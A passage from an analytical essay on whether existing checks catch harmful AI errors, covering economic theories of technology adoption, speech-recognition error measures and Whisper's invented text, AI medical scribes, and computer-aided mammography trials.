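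Pedota also argues that a model can store some tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. One interviewee imagines a decision tool learning from an experienced production director, which makes the director's expertise an asset of the whole company. If this works, a testing tool could provide some of the judgement that Cohen and Levinthal thought came only with years in the firm. But if the model being tested had learned from the same director, both would share the director's blind spots.

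Pedota also adds "cognitive duality", the ability to combine knowledge of a field with knowledge of AI. Models get worse as conditions move away from their training data, so somebody has to monitor and retrain them. An expert in the field can see that an output looks wrong, an AI expert can work out why, and the two need to talk often. One chief technology officer warned that companies should be careful when they begin to trust their algorithm, because it may misread a change in the business.

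The interviewees sell AI as well as use it, and Pedota did not count errors. The interviews give good reasons to think skilled staff still matter, but they cannot show how much harm those staff prevent.

### Electricity and the need for co-invention

Economists have a separate explanation for why the benefits of an important technology can take decades to arrive. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed that a few general-purpose technologies drive whole eras of growth. In their summary of the idea in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that such a technology has uses in many sectors, keeps improving, and makes research in the sectors that use it more productive. Inventions in those sectors then give the technology's makers a reason to improve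 it further.

Users' inventions are essential because a general-purpose technology opens up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions", as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put it. Later economists call this inventive work by users co-invention. It can include new software, workflows, jobs and ways of paying people.

The standard example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who switched to electricity but changed nothing else gained little. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, retells the economic historian Paul David's account, in which the gains came once owners had redesigned the whole factory around the production line. They also had to change how they organised,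 hired and trained workers, and develop new methods of process control by trial and error. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in the productivity statistics.

Syverson (2022) pointed out in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that more than half of American manufacturing plants still had no electricity in 1919. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that manufacturing productivity growth sped up markedly after the First World War, as firms adopted the new kind of factory.

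Process control is the closest equivalent here to verification infrastructure. It was one of many changes, and the history does not show how much of the gain came from it. A factory with excellent process control would presumably have gained little if its machines were still lined up along the old shafts.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson's talk shares its title with *The Productivity J-Curve*, in which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use a model to argue that a new technology's early years look disappointing partly because of flaws in the statistics. A general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, much of it in intangible assets that national accounts measure poorly.

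Suppose a lender has 100 staff who process 100 loans a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, training colleagues and organizing its past loan records. Output drops to 90 loans, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are doing valuable work. When they return to their old jobs, the lender processes 115 loans a day. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, which overstates the efficiency gain because part of the increase is a return on the ten employees' earlier work, which was never counted as an investment. On a graph, the fall and later rise look roughly like a J.

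When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected American data for intangible investment linked to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. They found that the effect of AI-related investment was small but growing, though this is now weak evidence about the present.

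Official statistics could easily miss investment in an outcome registry. A sector that has to build one for AI pays for it now and may look inefficient for years, while a sector that already has one paid for it long ago. This is a reason to expect older infrastructure to give a sector an advantage. However, the model covers broad classes of intangible investment, so it cannot separate the benefit of checking from the benefits of training or new workflows.

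### Why the same technology costs some adopters more

Agrawal and colleagues stress that co-invention costs some organisations far more than others. They cite a study of electronic medical records by Dranove and colleagues (2014), which found that hospitals in places with many health-technology workers eventually cut their costs. Hospitals elsewhere still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adopting the systems. All the hospitals were in the same sector and bought the same kind of technology, but some could not find people who knew how to make it work.

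Disagreement inside an organisation can be as big an obstacle as lack of skill. Agrawal and colleagues take their example from Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), who used records of 246,265 emergency visits to build a model that predicts which patients are having a heart attack. The model outperformed the doctors, who ordered invasive tests for many low-risk patients and missed many high-risk ones.

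Doctors have two ways of testing such patients. Cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, costs about $28,000 and gives a definite answer. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and a patient who tests positive needs the catheterisation anyway. Agrawal and colleagues worked out which option doctors and hospital administrators would each prefer, using rough figures chosen only for illustration.

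| Predicted risk of heart attack | Doctors prefer | Administrators prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Sending the patient home | Sending the patient home |
| 15% | Stress test first | Stress test first |
| 50% | Stress test first | Catheterisation |
| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

About 15% of the patients tested needed treatment, so without a good prediction the doctors and administrators can agree on a stress test for a typical patient. A better model sorts patients into higher and lower risks. With these figures, the two groups disagree about which of the two tests to use for patients whose risk is between about 19% and 62%. The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors might fight the decision, and resolving the dispute could require changes to billing or liability rules. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a hospital might reject the model to avoid the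 conflict, even though it would help patients.

The hospital in this example already has plenty of verification infrastructure, including a reference test and a large archive. Researchers used the archive to show that the model was better than current practice, but the hospital lacks agreement about how to act on the result.

### What the theories predict

Together, these theories treat verification tools as one of several complementary investments, so the tools' value depends on the others. Suppose an AI system makes 100 harmful errors a year. Checks catch 60, and staff act in time on half of those, preventing harm in 30 cases. A better test that caught 80 errors would prevent harm in 40 cases. In a better-run organisation, where staff acted in time on 90% of the errors caught, the same improvement would raise the number of cases prevented from 54 to 72, a gain of 18 instead of 10.

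If this is right, firms in the same sector should differ considerably in how safely they use AI, even when they share the same standards and registries. A sector that copies its tests from elsewhere should benefit little from them at first. Spending on more tests should do little good where too few people can act on the results.

Existing infrastructure also may not always be the best single predictor of safe use, because the best predictor depends on whether good records or skilled staff are scarce in the sectors being compared. If all the sectors have skilled staff but differ in their records, the records would be the better predictor, while staff and routines would be better if all the sectors have good records.

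The economists studied adoption, learning and productivity, and measured research spending, hospital costs and national output. None of them counted harmful errors, so the conclusion that the same investments lead to fewer failures is an inference that goes beyond their findings. It is a reasonable inference, because people who understand a tool well enough to profit from it are more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

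High absorptive capacity could also lead to more AI failures. Cohen and Levinthal expect firms with high absorptive capacity to look for new technical opportunities before poor results force them to. Such firms might adopt AI earlier and use it for riskier work, and so could have more failures than a firm that understood AI badly and did not use it.

### Safety limits and fast adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to spread slowly in the sectors where failure is most serious. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from adoption, because a laboratory breakthrough can happen long before a hospital or court changes what it does. In earlier work they collected about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Few used more complex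 machine-learning methods, and none used modern ones such as transformers, the design behind today's language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor name safety as a major reason for slow AI adoption. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate every condition it will meet, as hospitals learned from a sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic. Regulators often enforce this slower pace, for instance through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, or the curbs on automated trading that followed the 2010 Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor even see credible concerns that rules for high-risk AI have become too onerous.

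This argument deserves weight, and it is consistent with Catalini and colleagues' prediction that regulated industries will automate last. It also shows how failure counts can mislead, because a sector that hardly uses AI will have few AI failures whatever the quality of its checks. The evidence that safety causes the delay is weaker than the evidence that the delay exists. An insurer, for example, might keep an old formula because it is cheap, familiar and nearly as accurate as a newer one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that more empirical work on the reasons would help.

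AI's rapid spread since 2025 is the most serious objection to this view. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had already used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used AI so seldom that its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

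That reply is out of date, because AI use has grown quickly since then and agents now carry out long tasks on their own. Hours of human use are a poor measure of a system that works while its user does something else. The essay also described the effect of AI on real software engineering as modest, but coding agents have since taken on much longer and harder work. Software has many quick tests, so the rapid change there fits the theory that easy checking matters, but not a general expectation that change will take decades.

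The older theories can explain some of the speed. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, which found that advanced internet systems spread faster in big cities, where expertise was easier to find. Email and web browsing needed little expertise and were, if anything, slightly more common outside the big cities. Chatbots are similar to email because anyone can start using them without waiting for their employer to redesign anything. Rebuilding a hospital's emergency department around AI predictions would be more like installing an advanced internet system.

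But if staff can start using AI without any co-invention, they can also start without any checks. A regulator can hold back a medical device until somebody has validated it, but it has much less control over a nurse or loan officer who asks a general chatbot a question at work. The employer may have good tests and a long record of outcomes and still not apply them, because it does not know that its staff are using AI.

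How far this undermines the speed-limit argument depends on where adoption has grown since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for adoption figures that separate high-consequence uses from the rest, and AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. The total number of users makes neither distinction. It could double in a year whether hospitals and lenders kept making their most serious decisions as before or their staff quietly handed many of those decisions to a chatbot.

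## Speech recognition: whether the standard error measure catches the harmful errors

Speech recognition had an agreed error measure and public tests decades before doctors began using AI to write their notes. Few other areas of AI have such a long record of measurement, so speech recognition is a good test of fitness, the premise that existing checks catch the harmful errors. If a mature measure is enough to reveal dangerous mistakes, it should do so here.

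### Word error rate and the public tests

To score a speech recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript written by someone who listened carefully to the recording. They count the words the machine replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions).

*word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference*

Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient denies chest pain" and the software writes "the patient has chest pain today". The transcript has one substitution and one insertion against five spoken words, so its word error rate is 40%.

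Laboratories could compare their scores because they took the same tests. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* describes how NIST, from 1987, wrote the test rules and sent out the recordings for speech research programmes, including those of DARPA, the US defence research agency. As the systems improved, the organisers made the task harder, moving from recordings of people reading news articles aloud in the early 1990s to radio and television broadcasts with music and background noise. The lowest word error rate on broadcast news fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. Between 2002 and 2009, NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series added telephone calls and meetings, and anyone could take part. For comparison, the human-made closed captions in one news collection had a word error rate of 10.3%, according to NIST's *ASR Metrics*.

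The 1998 tests already suggested that people searching for a news story could tolerate many wrong words if the names were right. Researchers searched transcripts of about 100 hours of broadcasts for stories on a given topic. When machine transcripts replaced perfect ones, one university's search system dropped only from 0.567 to 0.508 on the standard retrieval score. NIST also found that error rates on names of people, places and organisations tracked search quality more closely than the other error rates it tried.

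### Why a lower score can be more dangerous

Suppose a doctor dictates a 1,000-word note about a patient, and two systems transcribe it. The first makes 50 small substitutions, such as "a" for "the" or "worsens" for "worsened". Its word error rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The second gets every word right but adds a sentence the doctor never said: "She also takes warfarin, five milligrams, every evening after dinner." That is ten insertions, so its word error rate is 1%.

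The second system scores five times better on the standard measure, but its transcript would lead a doctor to believe wrongly that the patient takes a blood thinner. The doctor might then postpone an operation or withhold another drug. The first transcript contains more errors, but none would tell the doctor anything false about the patient. The invented sentence is also harder to spot than a misheard word, which often looks odd in its place. Because the sentence is grammatical and medically ordinary, only somebody who was there or has the recording could tell that it is false.

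The formula gives the second system the better score because it counts every word equally, regardless of how readers will use the text. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians instead rate transcription errors by whether they change the clinician's understanding of the patient's condition and how much that matters clinically. The 50 small substitutions would probably score zero on such a scale.

### What the averages hid

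A test can also miss harmful errors because it uses the wrong recordings. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 19.8 hours of audio, with clips matched across the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the best overall, had rates of 27% and 15%. If transcripts with error rates above 50% are useless, 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips from white speakers produced useless transcripts.

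All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in North Carolina, New York State or Washington, DC. Their recordings came from separate collections, so differences in how the interviewers made them could explain part of the gap. Vocabulary does not seem to explain the gap, which was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Dialect probably explains much of it. Systems made more errors on speech with more features of African American English, and in Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the error rate was close to that for white Californians.

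In this case word error rate worked well. It revealed a serious problem as soon as somebody calculated it separately for each group.

Developers have been slow to do this routinely. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations took accents into account. They then ran the systems on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The average gap in word error rate between the standard accent and the worst-served one ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. Some new systems did far worse on an accent than earlier ones had, by as much as 65 points. Metzger and colleagues think this happens because developers notice straight away if a new model gets worse at standard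 American English, which every benchmark includes, but may never notice if it gets worse at Vietnamese English.

The evidence on African American English is older. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites 2024 evaluations in which newer models, including OpenAI's Whisper, still performed unevenly for speakers of this dialect.

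### Invented passages

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, was more accurate than most of its competitors, but it sometimes wrote sentences that nobody had said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened. They took 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for passages that changed from one run to the next and made the output longer than the human transcript, and then checked those passages by hand.

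The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method would miss invented text that was the same both times. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something they judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a false web address. One speaker said only that a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming, and Whisper added a worker in critical shock.

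Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of clips from other speakers. On average, 41% of the length of the aphasia clips contained no speech, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper seems to have filled some of the pauses. Aphasia often impairs typing as well as speech, so the people most likely to suffer from this error were among those who rely most on speech recognition.

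The worked example has a close counterpart in real data. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on similar interviews, using transcripts from October 2023. They found invented text only in Whisper's output, in at least 0.9% of clips. Yet after they adjusted for differences between speakers and recordings, Whisper had a lower word error rate than Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Amazon. A clinic choosing by word error rate would therefore have preferred Whisper to three services in which the researchers found no invented text. The ranking also depended on how the researchers cleaned the transcripts. Among speakers with aphasia, Whisper did better than Amazon when the transcripts were left nearly unchanged, but worse when fillers, fragments and repetitions were removed.

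### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and the following month it invented text on only 12 of Koenecke and colleagues' 187 problem clips. The researchers concluded that the fault was specific to OpenAI, because services from five other companies had invented nothing on the same clips. That was a weak test of the other services, because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed.

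*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that were among the most accurate in mid-2025. Four were versions of Whisper and three were made by Nvidia, and all seven invented text. The researchers chose difficult clips from company earnings calls, so the rates of invented text, 21% to 44%, do not reflect everyday use. But some transcripts with invented text had a word error rate of only 6.25%, the equivalent of one wrong word in 16. Word error rates for transcripts with and without invented text overlapped so much that a clinic could not rely on a cut-off to separate them.

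Word error rate can't be calculated for audio without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer systems other than Whisper did the same for 25% to 29% of its noise clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut the rate on their own clips from 87% to 27% by adjusting a model's internal activity.

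Speech recognition systems now seem to invent text very rarely on ordinary English speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports invented text in about 0.014% of test samples, or one in 7,000, for each of four recent models. A medical consultation is probably harder than these samples, since people pause, undress, cough and talk over each other, but easier than pure noise. Published rates run from one in 7,000 to more than one in three, so a clinic has to test a system on its own recordings to learn how often it will invent text.

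### When people checked the transcripts

Before the current generation of AI, hospitals that used speech recognition often had a person correct the text. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured how well this worked at two American health organisations in 2016. Doctors dictated their notes, software transcribed them, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcripts of 217 notes from the original audio and counted the errors at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

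| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 7.8% |

Some of the software's worst errors involved very few words. In one note, it inserted "no" before a finding of a blocked bile duct, so a patient with a blockage appeared not to have one. In a 1,000-word note, that error would add 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate.

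Transcriptionists removed 94% of all the errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The doctors' own review then cut the number of clinically significant errors from 41 to 21, but lowered the overall error rate only from 0.4 to 0.3. A manager who looked only at the error rate might have dropped the doctors' review.

The doctors were not thorough, though. Transcriptionists leave a mark where they can't make out a word, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The study covered one company's software. It shows how many errors people removed, but not how much harm they prevented, because it did not follow the patients.

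Removing the transcriptionist could leave many more clinically significant errors in the notes. The software's output contained 468 of them. If doctors had received it unedited and had caught about half of these errors, as they did with the edited notes, some 240 would have remained instead of 21. They might have caught a larger share, because raw output contains more obvious mistakes, or a smaller share, because they would have had far more to correct. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals shifted all the editing to doctors who lacked the time for it.

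### AI scribes in clinics

Many clinics have since adopted AI scribes, which transcribe the whole consultation and draft a clinical note that the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press report that clinicians had used one such tool, built on Whisper, in more than 7 million visits.

Word error rate can measure the accuracy of an AI scribe's transcript but not of its note. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that a transcript should match what people said, whereas writing a note takes judgement about what to leave out. Two good doctors could write different notes about the same visit, so there is no single reference to compare a draft with. Transcript accuracy and note accuracy may not be closely linked, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care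 Unit Rounds* calls for research on how speech recognition errors relate to errors in the note.

A transcript with no word errors can still lead to a false note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. The interpreter mistranslated the patient 10 times, and one scribe repeated 8 of those mistakes while the other repeated all 10. A scribe that transcribed the interpreter's English word for word would have a word error rate of zero on that speech, even where the interpreter had mistranslated the patient.

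The most detailed clinical figures come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), the doctors rated 356 of their own drafts. They found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these drafts wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another wrongly told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

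This 5.3% isn't comparable with the 63.6% of unedited notes in which Zhou and colleagues found a significant error, so the two figures don't show how much the technology has improved, though it may well have. Zhou and colleagues worked from the recordings and counted any error that could plausibly affect care, including through billing. The doctors at Davis relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and the 5.3% includes only the errors they rated most dangerous. They were also volunteers who wanted to try the tool. Because they rated drafts, the study doesn't measure how many errors remained in the signed notes, which matters most to patients.

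Other studies report a low but persistent rate of errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care, and none was consistently free of errors. *Beyond human ears* notes that reported rates of invented content, often 1% to 3%, depend heavily on what each study counts. Some mistakes are unlike any that a person would make. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. That error is easy to catch. But after a patient talked about having cancer, the same scribe wrote "continue chemotherapy" as advice in the cardiologist's note, which a hurried doctor could easily miss.

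### Who checks the notes now

The doctor who saw the patient is now usually the main check on the draft note, and often the only one. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians in one medical group considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked every note before submitting it. The group also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and found independent validation difficult because the companies keep their models secret.

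It is hard to measure how carefully doctors read the drafts. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor calculated how many words doctors changed, though technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these unedited. Those notes may have needed no changes, since doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, but the edit figures don't show whether doctors read them. The average share of words changed also ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects personal style as much as the quality of the drafts.

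Davis plans to keep tracking how many notes doctors edit heavily and how many they leave unedited, and to test whether the vendor's figures agree with doctors' ratings. A sudden rise in unedited notes might show that doctors had stopped paying attention, but it would not show which notes were wrong.

Finding harmful errors in signed notes would require comparing a sample of the notes with the recordings, as Zhou and colleagues did. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies have several reviewers check notes against recorded transcripts. A transcript may also contain invented text, so the audio would be a better reference, but only some clinics may keep it, and there is little public evidence on how many do. Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy, but afterwards the only way to establish what was said is to ask the people who were in the room.

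Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by using simulated patients. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared the output of a scribe that also receives video with a human record of staged medication histories, item by item. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Eight of the errors were in drug names, and another recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Counting factual errors comes closer to measuring harm than counting word errors does, but researchers built this test for scribes, so it is not existing infrastructure in the sense used here.

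### How far the measure helped

Developers could reliably use word error rate to tell whether their systems were mishearing fewer words, and it exposed the accuracy gap between Black and white speakers. For detecting invented text, the reference transcripts were more useful than the score. About seven months after OpenAI released Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues compared its output with existing human transcripts and found sentences that Whisper had added. Older infrastructure therefore helped catch a harmful error, but only because university researchers used it in a new way.

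The fitness premise therefore holds only in part. Speech recognition had excellent reference standards and test procedures, but the DARPA and NIST tests, like other AI benchmarks, included no record of outcomes. A planner who only counted benchmarks in 2023 would have rated it among the technologies best prepared for safe use. The planner would have learned more by checking the tests' validity, especially whether a system's score gets worse as its errors become more harmful. It often does for misheard words, but a single invented drug can matter more than 50 misheard words and barely change the score.

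## Radiology: whether validation before use prevents failures

Breast screening has the outcome records that speech recognition lacked. American clinics have used software to help read mammograms since 1998, long enough to compare the performance expected from tests before a product went on sale with its performance afterwards.

### What breast screening could already check

Now that most mammograms are digital rather than on film, radiologists can often call up a woman's earlier mammograms and compare them with the new one, as *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* explains. Digital archives also let researchers test new software on old images from patients whose outcomes they already know.

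In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, though American clinics mostly rely on one. German radiologists read independently, and if either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist before calling the woman back for more tests. The German programme still detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

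American radiologists grade mammograms on a shared scale, which makes their results easier to compare. US rules also require each clinic to follow up on suspicious mammograms and check the readings against biopsy results. In a 2002 survey of 43 clinics in three states, 36 gave radiologists feedback on their performance at least once a year.

A clinic that audits its own results can easily miss cancers in women it told were healthy, because a woman who later finds a lump may go to a different hospital. In the US, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded group of mammography registries, finds these cases by linking screening records to regional tumour registries.

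Screening services learn about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers. A healthy German woman who is called back usually finishes her tests within two weeks. A normal reading takes far longer to check. American researchers typically wait 12 months for interval cancers (those found between screenings) to appear, and Swedish women go one and a half to two years between screenings, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet. In its first months with a new tool, a service could see that it was sending fewer healthy women for biopsies but not that it was missing tumours.

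Results on interval cancers also need careful interpretation, because software can give a mammogram a high risk score without finding the cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible at the time and whether the software had marked the right place. Without the second check, a high score based on a harmless spot in the other breast would count as a success, even though it would not have led anyone to the tumour.

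When new software flags an archived mammogram that radiologists had passed as normal, researchers often cannot tell whether the software was wrong or had detected a cancer early, because nobody did a biopsy at the time. The lender in the earlier example had the same problem with applicants it had turned away. To find out whether the software is right in such cases, someone has to use it on new patients.

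### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection system made by R2 Technology. A radiologist first read the mammogram in the usual way, then switched on the software. It marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist looked at those areas again. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA (1998) said that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88.

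Few clinics used the software until insurers paid for it. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began paying in January 2001, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, and other insurers followed. Medicare raised its payment in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used such software for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

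Seven of the 43 clinics surveyed in 2002 had adopted ImageChecker, and in 2007 researchers used registry data to compare their results before and after. The share of women without cancer who got a normal result (the specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The researchers estimated that for each additional cancer the software helped to find, clinics would call back about 157 women and do 15 biopsies.

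The share of cancers that screening detected (the sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. But only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer, so the increase could easily have been due to chance. The researchers thought settling the question would take about 750,000 mammograms. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found no change in sensitivity and a small rise in the share of women called back, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

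Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, four fifths of them read with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Specificity was also almost the same, so the study found neither the extra false alarms of the 2007 results nor any sign of a benefit.

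One result suggested harm. Among 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, and radiologists may have used the software for harder cases. But the software could plausibly have lowered sensitivity, because in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, radiologists were less likely to act on some visible tumours if the software had not marked them.

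### Why the early tests misled

Much of the early support for computer-aided detection came from laboratory studies that measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. In a clinic, a radiologist also has to decide which marks to ignore. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which the software improves sensitivity by 20%. Radiologists would then find about one more cancer in every 1,000 women, but they would have to pick it out from among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Testing the software alone provides little evidence of whether a busy radiologist can do that.

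The tests before approval therefore had low validity, even though their reference standard was sound. The outcome records were better because they measured how the radiologist and the software performed together. The fitness premise held in this respect, since infrastructure built for human readers showed that the software brought no clear benefit.

However, the 2007 results came nine years after approval. They covered mammograms from 1998 to 2002 and cancers diagnosed up to the end of 2003, so waiting for the cancers accounted for only about one of those years. The rest went on waiting for clinics to adopt the software, collecting enough cases, and analysing and publishing the data. Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost to verify includes the feedback delay but none of these other, much longer delays.

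Correcting the problem took even longer. In the consortium's records, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with the software rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Part of this increase came from the switch from film to digital, but clinics clearly had not abandoned the software after 2007. In 2015 Medicare was still paying about $7 per mammogram for it and many private insurers more than $20, a total of over $400 million a year. Congress had required Medicare to cover the software, and the payment did not depend on what the registries found.

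The software may have been more useful in a different role. In Britain, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a 2008 randomised trial, compared one radiologist using such software with two working without it, and concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two. The American studies compared radiologists with and without the software. The same kind of product could therefore fail to improve on American practice and still save a British programme some work by replacing the second radiologist.

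### What the newer trials compared

Current mammography software learns from large collections of images, and researchers have tested it much more thoroughly than they tested ImageChecker before its adoption. The new trials differ in what the software replaced and which checks remained.

| Study | Reading with software | Reading without it | How the groups were formed | Missed cancers counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
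| Lehman and colleagues, US | Radiologist sees the software's marks | Radiologist alone | Ordinary use in clinics | Yes, for up to 12 months |
| Gommers and colleagues, Sweden | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI score | Two radiologists | At random | Yes, for up to about two years |
| Eisemann and colleagues, Germany | Two radiologists, at least one using AI | Two radiologists | Radiologists' own choice | Not yet |

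The Swedish MASAI trial, by Gommers and colleagues, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The trial therefore removed the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and women with suspicious results still had further tests.

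Researchers could check some results early. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 for the full trial and reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44.2%. The last women joined in December 2022, but the interval cancer results came out only in January 2026.

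The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. These results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, and the 18% is just inside the trial's 20% margin. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

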